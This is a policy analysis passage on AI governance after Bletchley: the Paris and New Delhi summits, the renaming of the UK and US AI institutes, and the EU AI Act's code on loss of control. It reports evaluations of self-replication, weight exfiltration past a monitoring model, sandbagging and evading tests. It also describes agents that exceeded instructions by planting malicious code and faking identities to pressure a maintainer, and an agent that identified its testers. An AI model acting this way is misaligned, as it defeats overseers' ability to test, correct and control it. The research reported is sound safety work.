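Bouverot argued that France was broadening a conversation that Britain had kept too narrow at Bletchley. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from some 30 countries, whereas Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. A sensible argument for the broader agenda is that most governments have no frontier developer to supervise, so a meeting about frontier models gives them little to do, while jobs, electricity and access to computing concern them all. The Paris statement has twice as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration's 29.

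Only 14 of the 58 countries that signed in Paris were new, including South Africa, Senegal, Morocco, Thailand and Uruguay. The African Union Commission was also new. Of the other 44 countries, 23 had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and 21 were EU member states that had not signed it individually, though the EU had endorsed it. Six Bletchley countries are missing from the Paris list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. The absence of the United States was especially significant because many of the leading developers are American.

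There is also little sign that wording about control had kept countries away. China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all accepted it at Bletchley, and many other countries were absent because Britain had kept the meeting small. The Seoul ministers' statement covered small businesses, linguistic diversity and developers' energy use as well as evasion of oversight. France could have invited a hundred countries and still proposed a paragraph on control. Some might have objected, and it is harder for a hundred countries to agree than for 30, but the first two summits give no reason to expect that the smaller or poorer ones would have refused.

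### New Delhi

India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in the Global South. Fortune (2026) reported that some attendees hoped it would help "middle powers" shape AI and keep its benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies.

Participants adopted the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact on 21 February. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reported that the first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and France.

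The declaration takes its guiding principle from a Sanskrit phrase meaning "welfare for all, happiness for all", and its preamble begins from the idea that people everywhere should share in AI's benefits. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists its seven pillars, or "chakras", as including access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science, social empowerment and human capital. No pillar is dedicated to control, oversight or the most capable models. The nearest, on secure and trusted systems, could cover models that evade their overseers, but also data protection or defending chatbots against hackers. Like the Paris statement, the declaration is not binding.

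The organisers could fairly claim wider agreement than Paris had produced. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), published by the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, described a broad global consensus on using AI for economic growth and social good. That description is accurate, and Washington, Beijing and Moscow could all agree to those aims because none of them had to accept a limit on its own developers. The Indian government also measured success by investment. Vaishnaw told reporters that the summit had secured infrastructure commitments of more than $250 billion, according to the Indian news channel NewsX. Fortune called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

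The summits' future as a place to discuss loss of control had been in doubt since Paris. Some European officials told CSIS after that meeting that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and would rather work through existing bodies such as the UN's new scientific panel on AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* suggested that a narrower approach to governance, built around security risks, might be more practical now that the series no longer had the role its founders intended. That approach could keep weapons and cyberattacks on the international agenda, and loss of control too if governments counted a model's own conduct as a security risk.

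## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

Britain treated a model's own conduct as a security risk after Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 24 February 2025, shortly after the renaming, he wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He sent the letter thirteen days after the Paris summit, whose statement Britain had declined to sign. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and his statement contains no such warning.

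Both institutes date from November 2023, and the British institute's first two partners were the American one and the government of Singapore. Both test powerful models by agreement with the companies, and neither can block a release. Because they started out so similar, differences between them after the renamings are easier to trace to the governments' choices.

### The British mandate before and after

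Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute on the second day of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to, at the far end, "humanity losing control of AI completely". Sunak had used almost the same words a week earlier in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), where he placed losing control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told the public not to lose sleep over it. The institute's formal mission, in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and it did not single out any particular risk.

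Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would work on. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. All the listed risks involve people misusing AI, and Kyle is quoted as wanting to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". Someone who read only the press release would conclude that the institute no longer worked on loss of control.

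Kyle also said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". On bias, these claims are hard to reconcile with the 2023 launch, when the government named bias as one of two social harms and promised tools for checking training data for it. Now the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle moved that subject to other programmes in his department, so the mandate narrowed.

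On 24 February Kyle sent two documents to Parliament. One of them, Kyle (2025), is a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. It repeats the list of misuse risks and the exclusion of bias. Citing the first *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle also warned that without "the checks and balances of people directing them", risks might come "from the models themselves", and that Britain could not afford to ignore them. He did not use the phrase "loss of control", but a model acting without people directing it is close to the definition of that phrase.

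The other document, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), is a written statement to both Houses. It contains the same warning and adds a sentence: "The Security Institute will be critical to this mission." With this sentence Kyle gave the institute some responsibility for a concern that he had only expressed in the letter. The wording is vague, but no other official text of that month connects the renamed institute to models' own behaviour.

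The public announcement covered only misuse, while Parliament heard about both misuse and models' own behaviour. Kyle placed misuse among the security risks "of today" and models' own behaviour among those of tomorrow. This recast the second risk as a security matter, keeping it in the mandate but with less urgency.

The British institute's remit depends on ministers' statements and has no force of law, so a later minister could easily drop Kyle's warning about models. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate on AI control, the government said in January 2025 that it intended to make the institute a statutory body, but the legislation had not yet appeared.

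### What the British institute did next

The announcement of the AI Security Institute's new name did not use the phrase "loss of control". Less than a month later, in March 2025, the institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* set out technical work on "misuse and loss of control" and described the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent systems.

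The AI Security Institute then published its full research agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, on 6 May, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) by techUK, the British technology industry's trade body. The agenda covers six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The autonomous systems team studies whether models can get round the measures meant to control them, and whether they are inclined to, for instance by trying to "permanently circumvent human control".

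Capability and inclination need separate tests. A model that could copy itself to another computer but never tries poses a different problem from one that keeps trying and failing, and an escape requires both capability and inclination. Most published evaluations measure capability, because a tester can ask the model to do the task. Inclination is harder to measure because the behaviour may be very rare, and a model may behave well because it recognises the test.

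The agenda is specific about what the team wanted to find out next. One planned test would see whether a model working on a developer's code could slip in a weakness that made the model's own weights easier to steal, without human reviewers noticing. Other tests concern sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The team listed three ways a model might hide:

- misbehave so rarely that a small sample of tests would miss it
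- wait for evidence that the date is later than any pre-release test
- recognise the test and underperform

The societal resilience work, new in 2025, touches on the passive kind of loss of control, which most official texts leave out. Its list of large-scale risks to track includes "widespread human overreliance on AI systems".

#### Self-replication and sandbagging results

The AI Security Institute published its main results in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing more than 30 frontier systems. One section is titled "Loss of control risks". To measure self-replication, the institute had built a benchmark, RepliBench, from tasks a model would have to master to spread across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In another task, a model has to smuggle out model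 weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system noticing.

The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on the 11 RepliBench evaluations that the institute tracked. By summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. They did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

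To escape, a model would need to complete the stages in sequence, undetected, so its chance of escaping is not simply 60 percent. If there were four stages and it had an independent 60 percent chance at each, with no second attempts, it would get through all four about 13 percent of the time. The actual chance could be lower, because RepliBench tasks are simplified, or higher, because a model could often try again. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed outside controlled conditions at that time. Its data cover only models released by October 2025, so the conclusion is now more than a year old.

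The institute found that models could convincingly sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. To see whether they did so unprompted, researchers ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently.

This reassurance depends on the monitor, which reads what a model writes, including its written reasoning, and would miss a model that kept its intentions out of the text. The institute also tried probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate when researchers gave a larger model a more complex task. The result rules out little beyond open and careless sandbagging in the models tested.

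#### Money, staff and ministers' answers

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. These figures cover all its work, including cyber, biology and crime, so they do not show how much goes to control. The Lords briefing describes two teams working on this. The control team designs and tests procedures meant to work even when a model is uncooperative, such as having people audit actions that an AI monitor has flagged as suspicious. The alignment team funds research on making systems follow human intentions, preferably with little human supervision.

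The clearest figure is for the Alignment Project, a consortium of funders that the institute leads. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that it would distribute up to £27 million. That maximum is shared among several funders and many projects, so it is not directly comparable with the institute's annual budget, but it is a substantial sum for a subject that the February 2025 press release did not mention.

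In March 2026 Narayan answered a parliamentarian who had asked how his department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. He said that many experts took the possibility seriously and described the institute's research, but gave no definition. In July 2025 a government-commissioned study by the research organisation RAND had recommended that governments and developers agree on a clear, shared definition. The lack of one matters in practice because an official deciding when to escalate an incident would need to know which definition applied.

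Narayan had been more definite in December 2025, when he called tracking AI's ability to evade human control one of the institute's research priorities in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that it pays for research on "potential loss of control".

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, also used his annual threat speech to raise the possibility that autonomous AI systems might one day "evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting a film plot, but thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. His warning is evidence that security officials consider more than hostile people and states, since an agency that deals mainly with spies and terrorists had counted AI that no human controls among the threats it should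 prepare for.

#### From an unlikely extreme to the prime minister's desk

The AI Security Institute continued this work in 2026. In April it published research on when and why models act against their users' intentions. The same month, its engineers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing. Despite their first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is a problem for testing whether models behave differently when they know they are being watched.

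Some of the evidence then came from accidents in the institute's own work. In August it reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had gone beyond their instructions during routine testing. According to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it.

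Access to models remained voluntary. In September, Manx Radio relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest Claude model to the institute for testing before release. Anthropic had promised to keep working closely with the institute in the press release that announced the new name. The institute could not compel Anthropic to submit the model, and it could not have done so under its old name either.

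By the autumn of 2026 the British government was talking openly about control. The AI Security Institute had become part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to its page on the government website. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister promised machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge" and gave the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards.

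At the end of November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing use of AI to build the next generation of models (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The directors believed, with high uncertainty, that without a change of course AI could outrun people's "ability to oversee and control" it. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

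In 2023 Sunak said people did not need to worry about loss of control yet. Three years later the institute he founded, now with "security" in its name, warned his successor about it in a letter. The letter is a judgement by two officials who stress their own uncertainty, but it is good evidence of what the institute works on. Burnham said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI when Britain hosts them in 2027, with control among its principles.

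### The American mandate

Lutnick's reason for the change was quite different from Kyle's. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd description of the institute, which was not a regulator and whose testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, from August 2024, were voluntary. The reporting duty that Trump revoked in January had belonged to a different part of the Commerce Department.

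The statement is useful mainly for its task list, which can be set beside what Kyle told the public and Parliament in February.

| Subject | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Ordinary crime | Fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team | Not mentioned |
| Bias and speech | Outside the institute's focus | Past "censorship" condemned |
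| Foreign AI | Test models "wherever they come from" | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
| Rules abroad | Not mentioned | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments |
| Models' own conduct | Risks "from the models themselves" | Not mentioned for American models |

Lutnick told CAISI to "focus on demonstrable risks" and gave three examples. If a demonstrable risk is one that has already caused harm, the phrase excludes severe loss of control, but it also excludes an AI-assisted biological attack, which is among his examples. If it means a risk that testers can demonstrate in a laboratory, it includes self-replication, which the British institute was already measuring. The word "demonstrable" therefore does not exclude loss of control. In practice, the three examples matter more than the word, because staff who must justify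 their budget will start with the risks the secretary has named.

The change is clearest in comparison with Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which had told the institute to test whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". Officials had been asking this about American frontier models. Lutnick's list contains a similar phrase, "covert, malicious behavior", but applies it only to adversaries' AI systems. The AI Action Plan did the same the following month.

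Lutnick's statement instructs CAISI to "evaluate and understand the capabilities" of AI systems, which is broad enough to let it test whether an American model evades oversight. But Kyle told Parliament that the risk could not be ignored, whereas Lutnick left it to the discretion of a small office whose political superiors had just complained about excessive caution.

### Staff, partners and published tests

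The American institute lost its director and faced staff cuts before it was renamed. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. The same month, Axios reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency, was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires. The institute was vulnerable because it was barely a year old. The report described an agency-wide plan, so it does not establish how many of the institute's testers left. Even so, Kelly's departure and the threat of cuts would have made it difficult to start new research.

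In March, Wired reported that NIST had revised the research agreement for the companies, universities and other groups that worked with the institute. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Kyle took bias out of the British institute's remit, while the American officials kept the word but reversed its political meaning. The revised agreement is stronger evidence of a change than the new name, because it sets out which contributions are welcome from outside researchers. It preceded Lutnick's announcement by three months.

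Model testing nevertheless grew. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. CAISI then had agreements with five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

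More companies agreed to give American government testers access after Biden's order was revoked, though Suresh Venkatasubramanian had expected companies to pull back. The agreements are voluntary, however, and CAISI said it had renegotiated the two older ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new terms dropped questions about models' own conduct.

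The institutes' published evaluations give some idea of their priorities. In late 2024, before either was renamed, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model on cyber skills, biology, and software and AI development. The last category is relevant to loss of control because a model that can do AI research could help build its own successors. CAISI's best-known publication since the renaming is a September 2025 evaluation that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on performance, cost, security and censorship. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals), the same model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests,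 compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The test of planted instructions is relevant to control, but there an attacker causes the loss of control, and the jailbreak test is about misuse. Neither measures whether a model would resist its own developer or hide what it can do. The British section on loss of control, which reports success rates over time, has no American counterpart.

That comparison covers only published work. CAISI has released few of its evaluations, and the federal testing framework connected with the June 2026 security order is unpublished. Some of the 40 evaluations may well have included tests of deception or self-replication. If so, American officials would have the results but other governments and the public would not, and CAISI would have cut back on publishing such tests more than on running them.

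### The international network

The international network that both institutes belonged to later changed its name too. Officials from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

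The network's new title contains neither "safety" nor "security". It describes a method, and every member could accept it, whether its government worried about runaway models or foreign competitors. The British institute had already used a looser form in its May 2025 research agenda, which called the group the "Network of AISIs", where the "S" can stand for either "safety" or "security".

Britain did not avoid the word "safety" everywhere, though. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security". British officials seem to have been willing to use the word when their partner did not object. The network's title is therefore weak evidence of any member's priorities, and it probably reflects what all the members, including Washington, could agree on.

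### Change of priorities or the same mission?

Some critics of the British renaming had concerns other than whether loss of control would be dropped. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the closer ties with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Khlaaf expected the government to turn towards military and intelligence uses of frontier AI, and warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to these systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluation to be insulated from partnerships with the industry.

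The announcement gave Khlaaf some grounds for concern. It presented the new security mission together with a government agreement to explore using Anthropic's Claude in public services, which made the state a prospective customer of a company whose models it tests. The institute has since done better than she feared on one count, publishing unflattering findings and reporting vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested. Her point about independence still stands, because a tester that relies on companies for access has a reason not to offend them, and by early 2026 the institute still lacked the statutory footing that might have changed this.

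Hogarth and Kyle claimed continuity, and on loss of control the evidence mostly supports them. The British institute probably published more on the subject after it dropped "safety" from its name than before. Staff finishing projects begun under the old name might explain a blog post in March 2025, but not the research agenda with new objectives in May, the Alignment Project's grants or the experiments of 2026, which required a decision to continue the work. The claim of continuity is wrong about bias and understates the growth of work on crime.

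Continuity was narrower in the American case. CAISI remained inside NIST, kept the voluntary agreements and tested more companies' models than its predecessor had. Anyone who valued the old institute mainly because it let government scientists examine unreleased models has reason to be satisfied. On loss of control, the critics have the stronger case, because the written tasks no longer cover it for American models, the partners' agreement dropped "AI safety", and the published tests cover other subjects.

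## The European Union's delayed duties and its code that names loss of control

In June 2025, when Lutnick left American models' own conduct out of CAISI's tasks, independent experts in Europe were finishing a code for AI companies that explicitly names loss of control. The European Commission published it on 10 July. A year later the EU postponed some of the AI Act's other duties, including a requirement that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems. The code is for the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, while the delay benefits a much larger group that builds or uses AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and policing.

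### The pressure to simplify

On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The 2022 proposal would have helped people suing over harm from AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its system did. This would have been especially useful in loss-of-control cases, because a victim who must prove why a model acted against its instructions needs facts that only the developer has.

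American officials objected to the EU's AI rules too. Two months after Vance's attack in Paris on excessive regulation, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft code. The pressure continued. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in August 2026 that Trump had threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after Brussels fined Google $1 billion under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

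In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French model developer Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models by two years. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. The Decision Magazine's *Europe's AI Act hits its first enforcement phase* reported the companies' fear of losing ground in advanced AI and concluded that Brussels had not given in.

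Three months later, the European Commission acted on half of the request. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), dated 19 November, proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems until supporting standards were ready, with a final deadline in case the standards took too long. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package to simplify EU digital law.

### What the EU adopted in July 2026

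Negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on the AI part of the package in May 2026. Parliament presented the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty, according to its account in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the governments followed on 29 June. The rest of the package, which includes data protection and cybersecurity, was still delayed in July because governments disagreed about its content, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported.

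The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. It replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act.

| Part of the AI Act | Start date in the 2024 law | Start date since July 2026 |
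|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The companies had asked for two years on everything. They got sixteen months on high-risk uses, twelve on products and nothing on general-purpose models.

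The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities, and compliance was costing more than expected. Businesses had worried about the August date for the same reasons, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The reasoning is fair, because a company that must build in human oversight before anyone has agreed on a standard has to guess what a regulator will accept. The same regulation also tightened the rules by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

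They also wrote that the changes would simplify compliance "without reducing the level of protection". That phrase describes the protection people will have once the duties apply. Until December 2027, they will have less than the 2024 law would have provided.

### Human oversight and the means to stop a system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The EU postponed both requirements.

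Article 14 never mentions loss of control, and a frontier model in a laboratory is not a high-risk system under the Act. A system becomes high-risk through its use, for example in marking exams, deciding who gets a benefit or running a power grid. But Article 14 does require overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. That requirement is the nearest thing in EU law to a rule against passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising judgement, and the EU postponed it along with the other high-risk duties.

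Some high-risk systems will also remain exempt after the delay ends. The Act applies to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. The European Union's regulation confirms that one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting Article 14. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. That exception covers many of the cases in which passive loss of control would matter most.

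For AI in products, the legislators let the Commission limit requirements, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives equal protection. They also removed machinery, including industrial robots, from the AI Act's direct scope. In exchange, the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. If it does so faithfully, the stop-button requirement will still apply to machinery under those rules.

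### What changed for general-purpose models

The regulation kept the start dates for the duties on general-purpose models, but it changed the status of the code and the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The 2024 law let the Commission approve a code of practice by a formal act and give it general validity across the EU. Legislators removed that power, explaining that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on a code that passes. The change closed off one way the code's definition of loss of control might have gained legal weight beyond the companies that signed.

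The AI Office gained authority in other respects. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, including the well-known chatbots. For these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, examine records, question staff and order a company to give access to the system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until a company cooperates. Its powers over the underlying models come from the original Act.

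### How the code treats loss of control

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The Commission appointed independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting. In a statement printed with the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

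An appendix lists four "specified" systemic risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The definition of loss of control, people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, comes with a list of what might lead there. In plainer words, the provider should look for a model that:

- has aims other than the ones people intended, or resists having its goals changed
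- reasons about itself, for instance by working out that a test is under way
- copies or improves itself, or builds and improves other AI systems on its own
- deceives people or seeks power

None of these is itself loss of control. A model can know that it is a model and still be under human control, for example. The list covers possible sources of the risk, most of which are the model's own inclinations and abilities and involve no attacker. The glossary's definition of deception includes sandbagging during an evaluation.

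A provider must always assess a risk on this list, even if its own screening suggests that the risk hardly applies. It must also define measurable capability tiers for the risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For risks off the list, it may use looser criteria. Because the definition of loss of control is not limited to irreversible losses, the provider must consider episodes it could recover from as well as catastrophes.

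#### The steps for a provider

Suppose a company is preparing to release a model that can write and run software for days without help.

The company starts by writing scenarios for each risk. A loss-of-control scenario might have the model copy itself to a rented server to avoid being replaced. The company then analyses the risk by testing the model. Its methods must be at least as good as the best available and reduce the chance of sandbagging. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. The company must normally bring in outside evaluators too. Finally, it estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, though a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

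Next the company compares the results with its risk tiers. For example, it might have decided that a model able to complete every stage of self-replication in a laboratory needs much stronger safeguards before release. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add protections and begin the assessment again. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says this process repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

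The company must normally give the AI Office a report by the day of release that explains why the company thinks the risks are acceptable and what would change its mind. For its most capable models, it must usually send an updated report at least every six months.

Incidents have their own timetable, which starts when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model was a cause.

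| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model taking its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

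#### What the code leaves open

The company sets its own tiers and decides whether it has met them. It has to justify both decisions to the AI Office, but it does not need permission to release the model. Two companies with different tolerances for risk could follow the same steps with the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

The incident categories are based on the harm done, so if a model evaded its overseers for a week but harmed nobody, the episode would count as a "near miss". The company would have to consider the episode in its assessments and might have to revise its report on the model, but the two-day and five-day limits would not apply. This is an awkward gap for loss of control, since one would hope to catch the problem before it causes harm.

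The code also does not require companies to build a shutdown mechanism, although it defines loss of control partly as being unable to shut a model down. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required one. The closest requirement in the code is to withdraw or recall a model whose risks are unacceptable, which assumes that the company is still able to do so.

Stix and colleagues would probably object to the code's emphasis on capabilities. They argue that nobody yet understands well enough how a model's abilities and inclinations lead to loss of control, and that policymakers should start with what they can already limit, such as the setting in which a system works, its tools and its permissions. The code lists tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk, but it requires tiers to be based on capability and makes other criteria optional. A company could therefore satisfy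 the tier requirement without writing down which passwords an agent may use. Capability tiers do have the advantage of giving warning before anyone mistakenly gives an agent passwords it shouldn't have.

The code is more concrete on security. Its definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by AI models as well as by people. Providers must protect unreleased models against theft or sabotage by the models themselves, for example with sandboxes. Unlike the American lists, the code therefore treats the conduct of a company's own models as a security matter. However, a company need not apply the security measures to a model weaker than one whose weights anyone can download, and the sandboxes are meant to stop a model from stealing its own weights, not specifically to stop an agent from attacking somebody else.

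### Drafts, objections and signatures

The code has included loss of control since its first draft, in November 2024, which listed six systemic risks and described this one as an inability to control powerful autonomous models. That list had separate entries for the automation of AI research and for large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the core list had shrunk to four. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, based its sample policy, *Safety and Security Framework*, mainly on that draft. The policy has the same four headings as the final code.

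The drafters had moved discrimination down to a list of risks for companies to consider, despite protests from civil society groups and members of the European Parliament. They put the automation of AI research under loss of control, as a possible cause, which widened that entry even as the main list got shorter. The final definition also omits the word "autonomous", so it covers any model that people can no longer reliably direct.

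The obligations around the list became lighter. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and its drafters had already removed numerical performance indicators. The final chapter has 10 commitments, partly because some were merged. It keeps the basic sequence of assessing a risk before proceeding but does not restore the numerical indicators.

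Companies lobbied against the code throughout, but their public complaints were about things other than loss of control. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that he said went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, and mentioned copyright and trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI called the copyright rules an overreach.

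The chairs defended the safety chapter as the best framework of its kind in the world, and some outside evidence supports its choice of measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts from fields including AI safety, infrastructure and discrimination about 27 possible measures. Three stood out: incident reports with shared security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The code includes versions of all three. Its requirement for outside evaluation is the weakest, because a company can go without it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the new model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

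Most of the chairs' statement lists what the Commission still had to do. They wanted a review of the chapter about every two years, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a unit to monitor the frontier of AI development, because they said nobody had that job. They also wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Their model for recruitment was the British institute, which, they noted, "does not even have regulation to enforce".

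The European Commission opened the code for signature that summer and warned on its page for the code that some signatories might not be listed immediately (European Commission, 2025). By the start of August, the companies had divided as follows.

| Position in August 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral, among others |
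| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

The list included Mistral, whose head had joined the call for a two-year pause a few weeks earlier, but no large Chinese developer. xAI's choice is the most interesting, because the chapter it accepted is the one that names loss of control. If that wording had been an obstacle for the industry, xAI could have said so.

### From a voluntary code to a binding duty

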